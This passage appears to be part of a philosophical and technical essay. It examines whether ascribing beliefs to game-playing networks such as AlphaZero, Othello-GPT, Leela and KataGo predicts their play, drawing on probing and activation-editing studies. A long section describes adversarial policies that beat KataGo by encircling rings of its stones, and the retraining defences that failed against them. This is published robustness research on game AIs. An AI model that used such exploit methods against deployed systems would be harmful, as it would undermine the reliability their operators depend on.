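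Chalmers concedes that algorithmic explanations will often predict better than explanations in terms of beliefs and goals. He defends talk of beliefs and goals because people can understand it, and because it gives reasons and covers many cases at once. Predicting AlphaZero's moves from its parameters therefore doesn't show that attributing beliefs to it helps, since simply running the program predicts its moves perfectly. A fair test would have two people with the same computing power forecast its play in unusual positions, one using beliefs read off its inner states and the other using only its past games. If the first person's forecasts were no better, the beliefs read off its inner states would have added nothing to prediction.

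Dennett can accept this use of internal evidence without changing his view. For him, the correct interpretation is the most predictive one, whether the interpreter finds it by watching games or by studying the network. But he and Cummins would still disagree about the queen. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" predicts well for both the program that builds the goal and the one that executes the instruction, because both bring the queen out against weak and strong opponents alike. Cummins finds an explicit goal in the first and only a built-in habit in the second. Dennett would treat them differently only if their play gave him a reason to, for instance if only one of them cleared a path for its queen.

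## What probes have found inside game-playing networks

To investigate whether AlphaZero's network keeps track of threats to the enemy queen, researchers can label a large set of positions by whether the player can capture that queen and record the network's internal activity on each one. They then train a probe to predict the labels from the activity and test it on positions it hasn't seen. If the probe predicts well, they can read the information from the activity, but they need a different kind of experiment to find out whether the network uses it.

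### How researchers train and check a probe

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that gives each position a number. Some of their concepts have only two values, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and others vary continuously, such as king safety. They took many from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation and wrote another 116 themselves. They drew positions from 100,000 human games, trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions, and tested most probes on another 30,000.

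Let c be the value of a continuous concept in position n, and z the network's activity at some layer. Training the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left(w \cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert w \rVert_1 + |b|\right)$$

The first term is the average squared error. The second penalises large weights and pushes most weights to zero, so the probe relies on only a few of the layer's 16,384 numbers. McGrath and colleagues score the probe's predictions with r², which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

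Researchers keep the probe weak because the position already determines every concept. A powerful enough probe could compute from the raw input whether the queen is in danger, and its success would reveal nothing about the network. A network can't add information to its input, only make some of it easier to use. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the raw input to see how much the network's computation had helped. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that the probes couldn't fit just anything. Other researchers compare a trained network with an untrained copy whose parameters are still random.

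### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Probes could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position surprisingly well from AlphaZero's network. After ten layers, r² was above 0.75 from step 64,000 of the million-step training run onwards. Probes also did well at detecting whether a player could capture the enemy queen and whether the opponent was threatening mate. They did worse at predicting Stockfish's combined score for threats, perhaps because AlphaZero weighs threats differently. They could barely detect some concepts, a disproportionate number of which concerned pawns. This may be a limitation of the probes, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a probe can use only a few numbers from the network.

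Most concepts were absent from AlphaZero's network at the start of training. Probes' predictions of Stockfish's score began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. Predictions of many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from the concepts. Material mattered most in these predictions early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

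Most of these findings could already be inferred from the program's play. Anyone who has watched AlphaZero avoid losing its queen would say that it knows when its queen is in danger. The probe for mate threats is more informative, because its accuracy keeps improving through the layers. A mate threat depends on a move the opponent hasn't yet made, so McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead without the tree search. The probe alone can't establish this, because the network could instead have learned to recognise common mating patterns.

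The probe's largest errors show how much its results depend on the experimenter's choice of concept. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's estimate was furthest from Stockfish's score. In 12 of them the estimate was more favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take the black queen. Stockfish's formula ignores the capture because the search normally plays it out before applying the formula. AlphaZero's network seems to have taken the capture into account, so the probe's estimate counted as an error. The same network activity might have given a better result if the researchers had chosen "the score once the captures are over" as their concept.

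Choosing a concept to probe for is therefore part of interpreting the network, much as choosing which beliefs to ascribe is part of taking the intentional stance. A low score may mean only that the network divides up positions differently. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. The early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which they describe as drifting toward "alien representations". McGrath and colleagues saw a similar drop for threats and material in AlphaZero and suggest two more ordinary explanations. The deeper layers may no longer need the information, or they may encode it in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

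### Othello-GPT and its board

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it. The obvious remedy is to change the network's activity and see whether its moves change, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Researchers have had more success with a simpler game.

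In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict which moves could come next from only the list of moves so far, with each move written as one of 60 arbitrary symbols. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its first choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. It can't have done this by memorising games, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal choices only 0.02 per cent of the time.

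From the intentional stance, Othello-GPT knows where the discs are and wants to make a legal move, but it doesn't want to win, because it wasn't trained to. Li and colleagues looked for a record of the board inside the network by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about more than 20 per cent of the squares at every layer of the network. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer of their own, were wrong about only 1.7 per cent at the network's best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe might be computing the board itself. The probe can't have done this entirely by itself, because the same kind of probe got about 26 per cent of the squares wrong when trained on an untrained network.

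In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to label discs "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. The probes got up to 99.6 per cent of the squares right, compared with 75 per cent for black and white. The likely reason is that "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. To name the colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network had no good record of the board.

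For predicting moves in ordinary games, the choice of labels makes no difference, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into a colour. But it made the activity much easier to edit. Li and colleagues had edited the board by adjusting the activity bit by bit until their probe reported the board they wanted. Nanda and colleagues simply added a multiple of the probe's own direction:

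$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here x is the network's activity, d is the direction for, say, "mine" on a particular square, and α sets the size of the change. If the network uses its record of the board, it should predict the moves that are legal on the edited board.

After Li and colleagues edited the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board almost perfectly. They counted both the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it predicted as errors. Across 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, with boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The simpler method of Nanda and colleagues left an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they removed a disc.

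Here, an observer who took the intentional stance using only the game so far would ascribe to the network a true belief about the board and wrongly expect moves that are legal on it. Consulting the probe would lead the observer to ascribe a false belief and predict the moves correctly. Baldwin gives an even better example in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*. He edited the disc on corner square A1, which should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the network stopped predicting a legal move to B4. The probe showed that this happened because the edit had also accidentally changed the disc on B2, and the network's predictions were right for the board it now represented.

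Dennett could reply that these are facts about a network that somebody has tampered with. Without interference, Othello-GPT makes so few illegal moves that a probe has hardly any errors to predict.

Baldwin also found a feature that probes could read accurately but that he could not fully edit. He trained a new network on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board and chose the legal move closest to it 80 per cent of the time. Probes identified the preferred corner with up to 99 per cent accuracy. When he pushed the network's activity toward a different corner, at best he changed its first choice without removing the old preference. Stronger pushes made the network give legal and illegal moves similar probabilities. In a control experiment, probes trained on the original network, which had seen only unbiased games, still reached 93 per cent. This suggests that any record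 of the board is enough to identify the preferred corner, since discs tend to gather there.

Saying that Baldwin's network "expects this player to go for the top left" predicts its behaviour well from the first few moves of a game. This looks like the situation Dennett described, in which ascribing a belief predicts behaviour well but nobody can find a separate state for that belief. The evidence is weak, though, because someone with a better editing method might still find one.

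### One model of the board or many local rules

The edits don't show how Othello-GPT computes the board from the list of moves, or the legal moves from the board. It may have learned something like the rules of Othello, or it may have learned a large collection of narrow rules, such as "A1 is legal if B2 is yours and C3 is mine".

In Othello, a move is legal if, in some direction, there is an unbroken line of the opponent's discs followed by one of the player's own. There are 960 such patterns, counting every playable square, direction and length of line. A network with a separate rule for each pattern would find every legal move without any general idea of a line. It would also respond correctly to edits to its record of the board, because changing a disc changes which rules apply. The editing experiments therefore show that the network uses a record of the board, but not that it has a general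 grasp of the game.

Othello-GPT can't work out the board as a person would, by replaying the game and turning over discs after each move. That can take up to 60 updates in sequence, and the network has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues found that it also represents which discs have just changed colour, but they don't have a full account of how it builds the board.

They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where all 64 squares could be read correctly. This became more common towards the end. They suggest that late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, some shortcut may be enough to predict them. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predictions as it should, leaving 0.112 errors on average. The network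 therefore seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

Later work supports both the view that these networks learn the board and the view that they rely on a collection of rules. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and used an unsupervised method to recover the board layout from them with up to 99 per cent accuracy. They regard this as much stronger evidence that such models learn the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) accepts that the network works out the board before the legal moves, but uses decision trees, which are sequences of simple questions about the board, to look for individual neurons that follow rules. These results are compatible, since a network can have an accurate record of the board and still process it with a collection of rules.

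Whether the network uses narrow rules or a general procedure could matter for prediction, because narrow rules should fail in situations that were rare in training. Baldwin's corner-favouring network predicted legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time on games like those it was trained on, but 98.6 per cent on unbiased games, where its error rate was seven times higher. An observer who said only that the network knew the rules would not have expected this. But an imperfectly learned general procedure might produce the same drop.

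*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as having an internal model of the game, but the paper's account includes a convention that assigns each of the 60 symbols to a square. The network never had access to that convention, so its states could just as well describe another game with the same structure, as with noughts and crosses.

### Looking ahead without a search

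Leela Chess Zero's network receives the board directly, so the interesting question is whether it represents future moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, with the tree search switched off. They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn must capture it, and a white rook then gives mate on h4.

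Leela's network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test whether the activity on h4 affected the decision to play the knight move. They made a copy of each puzzle with one small change, such as an extra piece. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced one square's activity with that from the altered copy. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) typically cut the probability of the right first move from, say, 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Doing it to the most influential of the squares with no special role in the puzzle would have cut the probability only to about 37 per cent.

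They also found a route the information takes. Transformers use numbers called attention weights to control how much information passes from one square to another, and this network has about 1.5 million of them. Setting to zero only the weight that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's cut the probability from 50 per cent to below 18 per cent in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the later move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) has since identified other parts of the network involved.

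The probe adds little to what an observer could already predict. Each of these puzzles has a single best line, and a strong player who assumed that Leela wanted to win would also expect the rook to come to h4. The experiments are more useful for explaining why Leela plays the knight move. It may do so because the rook will then give mate, or because knight sacrifices near a king tend to work, and the results favour the first explanation.

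An observer could also have tested this from outside by blocking the rook's path to h4 and seeing whether Leela still gave up the knight. Jenner and colleagues used this kind of test to prepare their altered puzzles, keeping only the changes that affected Leela's choice a lot and the weaker network's choice a little. The internal evidence shows where the information is and how it reaches the decision. It doesn't show that the network compares several lines, as a real search would, and it comes only from hard puzzles that Leela solved. Nobody knows how often the network looks ahead in quieter positions.

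### Winning moves that Leela drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the same network failed to solve. They fed the activity after each layer to the part of the network that produces the policy, skipping the layers in between, to see which move the network would have chosen. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some middle layer but below another move in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles and found 8,648 difficult ones, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

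About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. It may have failed to detect that the sacrifice would win, or detected this and still favoured a safer move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and got results similar to those for solved puzzles, so the network seemed to be looking ahead along the winning line. They then edited the activity near the end of the network so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its moves. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the edit solved 519 more and lost 129. Pushing the activity in random directions helped much less.

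This supports the second reading, although an observer could have got some of the evidence without looking inside the network. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. Its value estimate and its choice of move conflicted, so it is hard to say what the network as a whole believed. Dennett would have to ask which system he was predicting. If he assumed that Leela knows the sacrifice wins, he would predict the policy's moves badly but the full program's moves well, because the full program plays the winning move if it searches for long enough.

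Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of the alternative explanation that the network wants safety more than it wants to win. They ran the search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search's visits went to the winning move, so training would have rewarded the network for choosing it. By that standard, the quiet move is a mistake. The network seems to have learned a kind of caution that suits most positions and applied it in a few where it doesn't work.

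It is less clear that this helps predict which puzzles the network will fail. In the ordinary puzzles, 57 per cent of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of the solved ones, so knowing that a puzzle involves a sacrifice roughly doubles the odds that the network will drop the winning move. But the network solved 88.6 per cent of these puzzles overall, so it is still much more likely to solve a puzzle with a sacrifice than to drop the winning move. An observer could have noticed the same tendency to avoid sacrifices just by watching it play. Examining the layers on a particular puzzle would give a better prediction, but by then the observer has run nearly the whole network and could simply wait for its move.

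Sandmann and colleagues mention that other researchers have found learned planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They themselves found that a network can work out the right plan and still not follow it, which is a reason for caution about all such discoveries.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

These experiments all looked for concepts that people had already thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts that people don't have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had also examined. They then looked for a direction in a layer of the network along which activity was higher at each step of the preferred line, using as few of the layer's numbers as possible.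 The researchers didn't have to name a concept in advance, but they still assumed that a concept is a single direction and that it separates good plans from bad ones.

This produced many directions, most of them useless or already familiar. To filter them, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept. They kept the concept if the training helped this student choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. Their choice of student alone removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of those remaining, because the network's activity on grandmasters' games accounted for them just as well as its activity on AlphaZero's own games.

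In one of the resulting puzzles, White has a queen and rooks aimed at a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. An observer who assumed that AlphaZero generally prefers to attack would have predicted the wrong move.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve a set of puzzles. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

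| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so these scores also measure how well the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero. If each position had 35 legal moves, and AlphaZero was equally likely to have played any of the other moves when a grandmaster was wrong, recording its move would take an average of 4.6 bits using their first answers and 3.7 using their later ones. A saving of almost a bit per move is large for players who were already among the best in the world.

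The improvement may not be entirely due to the concepts. The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts they studied, the same on 3 and worse on 2. If the teaching had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, at least eight would be improvements about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. A second group who studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped rule this out. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison for the student network, which learned much more from the concept positions than from ordinary ones.

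The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, as anyone studying AlphaZero's games would. They never saw the network's activity or a description of any concept. Schut and colleagues used the internal evidence to choose which positions to show them, and the grandmasters then learned to predict AlphaZero from its play. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and defensive aims, but they warn that this explanation may not capture it fully. If the teaching did work, the grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero even though no one could state exactly what it believes.

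## Losses by KataGo that belief ascription did not predict

In 2022, researchers trained a program that beats KataGo in about 97 per cent of games, at settings where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet a novice can beat their program. An observer who assumed that KataGo understood the game would have predicted the wrong result in nearly every game, so these losses are a severe test of the intentional stance.

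### When a group of stones is safe

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. When the opponent occupies the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A surrounded group can survive by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent can't usefully play in either eye, because a stone there would have no liberties, and can't fill both at once. A group without two eyes has to connect to a safe group or capture some of the stones around it.

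Good players leave safe groups alone because defending them wastes a move, so when a strong player ignores a group, observers conclude that the player thinks it is safe. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played a three-game match against KataGo. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 remarked in its report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), that when such a program ignores an unsettled group, human opponents are almost certain that it has a reply ready. Shin won the match 2–1, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). But he received a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move.

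### The encircling attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program they call an adversary, much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero. But the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. The first adversary got KataGo's network, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The researchers blocked that method and trained a second adversary, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

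The second adversary starts by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that form a closed ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually removes its liberties. KataGo usually has many chances to save the ring, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late and loses so many stones that it loses the game.

This adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. The adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million, which can take over an hour a move on a good home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo five positions from games it had lost, each its last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five even after searching a billion positions.

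A human can play precisely enough to carry out the attack. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several strong Go programs.

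For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary began its encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that someone who had played for a few months might have found.

### Attempts to fix it

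In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with rings of stones. By May 2023, the original adversary won almost no games against the newest network. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47 per cent of games against that network at 4,096 visits a move, again by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions and tried two more defences. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. Each of these results comes from an attacker trained against the network in question:

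| Network under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers changed the size of the ring, its place on the board or the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and find every version about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo could resist one and lose to another.

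Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve a ring of stones, which won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids.

At the end of 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited these attacks as known ways to exploit KataGo. *ResTNet* (2024) had proposed mixing convolutional and transformer layers, because judging a large ring requires a view of the whole board. Tseng and colleagues mention that such a hybrid resisted the attacks better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. AI Sensei, an analysis service that adopted one of KataGo's own transformer networks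 in 2026, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights" in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, but that is not a test against an attacker. Since the 2024 transformer lost most of its games, the change of design alone is little reason to think the weakness has gone.

### Two ascriptions that part at the ring

An observer might say that KataGo believes a particular group of its stones is safe, or that it understands which groups are safe. In ordinary games both descriptions lead to the same predictions, because KataGo defends the groups that need defending and ignores the rest. When an adversary surrounds a ring of its stones, the belief that the ring is safe still explains why KataGo plays elsewhere, but an observer who assumes KataGo understands which groups are safe will wrongly predict that it defends the ring.

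But an observer who wants to forecast the neglect has to ascribe to KataGo the false belief that the ring is safe before KataGo ignores it. Dennett's 1981 rule is instead to ascribe all the truths that bear on a system's interests and that its experience has made available. KataGo's input shows every stone, and the fate of a large group decides the game. An observer following the rule would therefore ascribe to KataGo the true belief that the ring is in danger, and would predict that it saves the ring, as a rational player with that belief would.

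The error makes the results take more bits to record. An observer who gave KataGo a 99 per cent chance of winning each of those 1,000 games would need 6.64 bits to record each loss and about 6,460 bits for the whole series, whereas a plain list of the results takes 1,000 bits. Someone who knew about the attack and expected KataGo to lose 97.3 per cent of the time would need about 180 bits.

KataGo's value estimate would have helped an observer predict its play. If the estimate is 99 per cent in a game that depends on the ring, the observer can infer that KataGo takes the ring to be safe and will not defend it, even without knowing that rings are a problem for KataGo.

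Once people knew about the flaw, ascribing beliefs to KataGo became useful again. Wang and colleagues describe the last step of the human version of the attack as guaranteeing the capture "before the victim realizes it is in danger". A player who follows that advice takes the intentional stance toward KataGo, ascribes to it the false belief that the ring is safe, and wins. Most of the prediction still comes from assuming that KataGo is rational, because a strong player who thought the ring was safe would play elsewhere.

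### Stich's objection

The philosopher Stephen Stich thought that errors were a general problem for Dennett's account. His critique *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, first published in 1981) argues that it makes no sense to say that an ideally rational system has miscalculated or overlooked something, yet people constantly say this about each other. For example, an astronaut who sends a spacecraft into a spin may have got the arithmetic wrong or forgotten about a nearby asteroid that was visible through the window.

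Stich disputes Dennett's claim that when a prediction fails, people doubt the information or goals they ascribed before they doubt the rationality. His example is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little change. People first assume that the boy is bad at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. The same reasoning applies to KataGo. Its input includes every stone on the board, and it plainly isn't trying to lose, so the natural conclusion is that it misjudges rings of stones.

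Stich also attacks Dennett's reason for expecting rationality. Natural selection favours methods that work in the conditions an animal usually meets, and these methods can be invalid and fail elsewhere. Self-play has the same limitation, because if rings hardly ever come up in training, a method of judging groups that goes wrong on rings has almost no effect on KataGo's results there.

Dennett has three replies. The first is that his procedure ends with lowering the estimate of rationality after a flaw appears, and he never claimed that the stance would let an observer foresee the flaw. But lowering the estimate overall would make the forecasts worse, because KataGo's play elsewhere on the board is still superhuman, so the observer has to lower it only for rings.

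Stich calls this kind of repair the "soft line", on which observers use a range of intentional stances, each with its own specified defects. He prefers it to insisting on perfect rationality, but notes that Dennett had doubts. Dennett compared building a permitted amount of error into a theory of belief to adding a rule to chess under which a game with no more than *k* illegal moves counts as legal. Dennett later accepted that people learn about each other's failings from experience and add what they learn to the assumption of rationality. That seems enough for KataGo, though the observer then bases the crucial forecast on experience and only the rest on the assumption of rationality.

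Dennett's second reply is to accept that sometimes there is no fact about what a system believes. In 1981 he compared people who seem to hold contradictory beliefs to a partly melted amplifier, whose wiring nobody can draw in the usual symbols. His third reply is to change stance and treat the failure as a matter of design. In an example Stich quotes from *Brainstorms*, an onlooker at a chess game predicts that a player will "forget all about your knight after you move the queen". Dennett called such forecasts loose generalisations about human frailty, and expected that anyone who supported them rigorously would end up restating them in terms of design or physics.

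Stich's own theory is that people ascribe beliefs by comparing others with themselves, so they can easily describe familiar mistakes but can't say what someone believes if that person reasons very differently from them. Yet Go players found it easy to say what KataGo believed about the ring, even though hardly any human player would make its mistake, and that description helped them win.

### A false belief, a different concept or a design flaw

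The simplest explanation is that KataGo has an ordinary false belief. Dennett held that a false belief needs a special history, in which something goes wrong and the system then reasons sensibly from the error. David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested a mechanism that would supply such a history. Information passing through the network may travel around the ring of stones without any sign that it has returned to its starting point, so that the network counts the same liberties several times. KataGo would then believe that the ring had plenty of liberties and reasonably conclude that it was safe.

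An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this reading. They changed the colour of one stone to break a ring, without changing any group's liberties or fate, or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo gave the two positions very different evaluations. If KataGo believes that closing a ring protects a group, it should also try to close one when a group is in trouble, even if this does no good. An experimenter could set up positions to test this.

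Another diagnosis is that KataGo's concept of a safe group differs slightly from the human one and agrees with it except on rings. Tseng and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". Stich's theory also gives this diagnosis some support, because he thinks people hesitate to ascribe a belief to someone who would draw very different conclusions from it. On this reading, KataGo's judgement of the ring may be correct by its own concept, and only observers who translate that concept as "safe" see an error.

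Whatever KataGo's concept is, it is closely connected with capture. KataGo defends groups that are about to lose their last liberties, and its estimate drops sharply when its search finally reaches the capture of the ring. If its concept had nothing to do with avoiding capture, the capture wouldn't count against its earlier judgement. KataGo seems instead to be judging the same thing as human players and getting it wrong.

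A comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* raises two possibilities. KataGo may almost have the human concepts, with one or two bugs that more training would remove, or it may have so many small errors that someone can always train a new attacker. Later experiments give some support to both. Most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found use rings, which suggests one main bug. But training on some rings protected poorly against others, which suggests that KataGo learned corrections for particular rings instead of how to handle rings in general.

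The ascription "It believes that closed rings are safe" is short and predicts the 2022 network's play very well. The retrained networks defend some rings and neglect others that look much the same to a person, so an accurate ascription to them would need a long list of exceptions. Dennett's second reply seems right for those networks. There may be no fact about whether they believe that rings are safe, although there are still facts about which rings they will defend.

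The remaining diagnosis is a design flaw, which an observer should describe without mentioning beliefs. If Wu is right about the repeated counting, an engineer could predict which shapes will cause trouble before anyone tries them, which isn't possible from a list of past failures. But nobody has confirmed the mechanism. Until someone does, the design stance offers little more than the rule that KataGo misjudges closed rings, which restates the false-belief diagnosis.

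### Whether ordinary games gave a warning

KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and amateurs trained with it heavily, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the flaw before they did. Rings are very uncommon in normal play, and the researchers learned of the flaw only after their adversarial program had found it.

A record of ordinary games would even have favoured the wrong interpretation. "KataGo understands which groups are safe" is shorter than the same statement with an exception for rings. If the record contains no lost rings, the exception lengthens the description without making it fit the record any better, so an interpreter looking for the shortest accurate description would leave it out. Self-play could be even more misleading, because when both sides misjudge a ring in the same way, neither has a reason to attack it, and the ring survives as if it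 were safe.

Games in which KataGo saves a ring are weak evidence too. In six of ten games that the adversary lost, KataGo broke through the encirclement, so the adversary never had a clear chance to capture the ring. But the moves KataGo used to do so were also typical of a player tidying up a won game. An early version of KataGo resisted one stage of the attack better than later versions, apparently because it played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is unlikely to eat a poisonous one, even if bad at identifying poisonous ones.

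Go programs had often struggled with ladders, a beginners' tactic in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. A stone on the far side can decide whether the group escapes. Programs also sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to lose its last liberty. KataGo's developers dealt with both problems by computing the relevant facts separately and giving them to the network as input. An interpreter who knew this history had reason to doubt KataGo's judgement of large, winding groups, though not of ring-shaped groups in particular.

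Positions that nobody would reach in a normal game give better warning of these losses. If an interpretation covers what KataGo would do as well as what it has done, KataGo's response to a surrounded ring of stones was always part of the evidence, and anyone could have set one up on a board. But an interpreter first had to think of testing rings, and nothing in KataGo's ordinary play suggested it. The adversary program found them without ascribing beliefs to KataGo, by using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies and keeping the moves that won.

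### What the network's activity shows

Wang and colleagues also looked for the flaw inside the network by comparing its activity on positions with a complete ring and on nearly identical positions without one. The clearest difference was at layer 26, which has 256 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. Two or three of these channels changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. These channels also differed in a similar way between the 2022 network and a later one trained on ring positions. They showed no unusual response when the researchers altered a stone in a position whose ring was already broken.

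These channels are evidently connected with the flaw, but Wang and colleagues caution that they may not be its source, because the ring-trained network already differs clearly from the older one several layers earlier. The researchers also did not edit the channels, as others edited Othello-GPT's record of the board, to see whether KataGo would then defend its ring. Without that experiment, it is unclear whether the channels are part of the faulty judgement or a side effect of it.

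The transformer results make the mechanism harder to identify. One earlier suggestion was that a convolutional network learns a local method for judging groups, which fails on large ones. A transformer doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, yet Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to the same kind of attack, and it misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board. They now suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent that evaluates positions as it does. That could explain why training never corrected the error, but not what the network computes when it evaluates a ring.

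## How expert commentators ascribe beliefs and plans to engines

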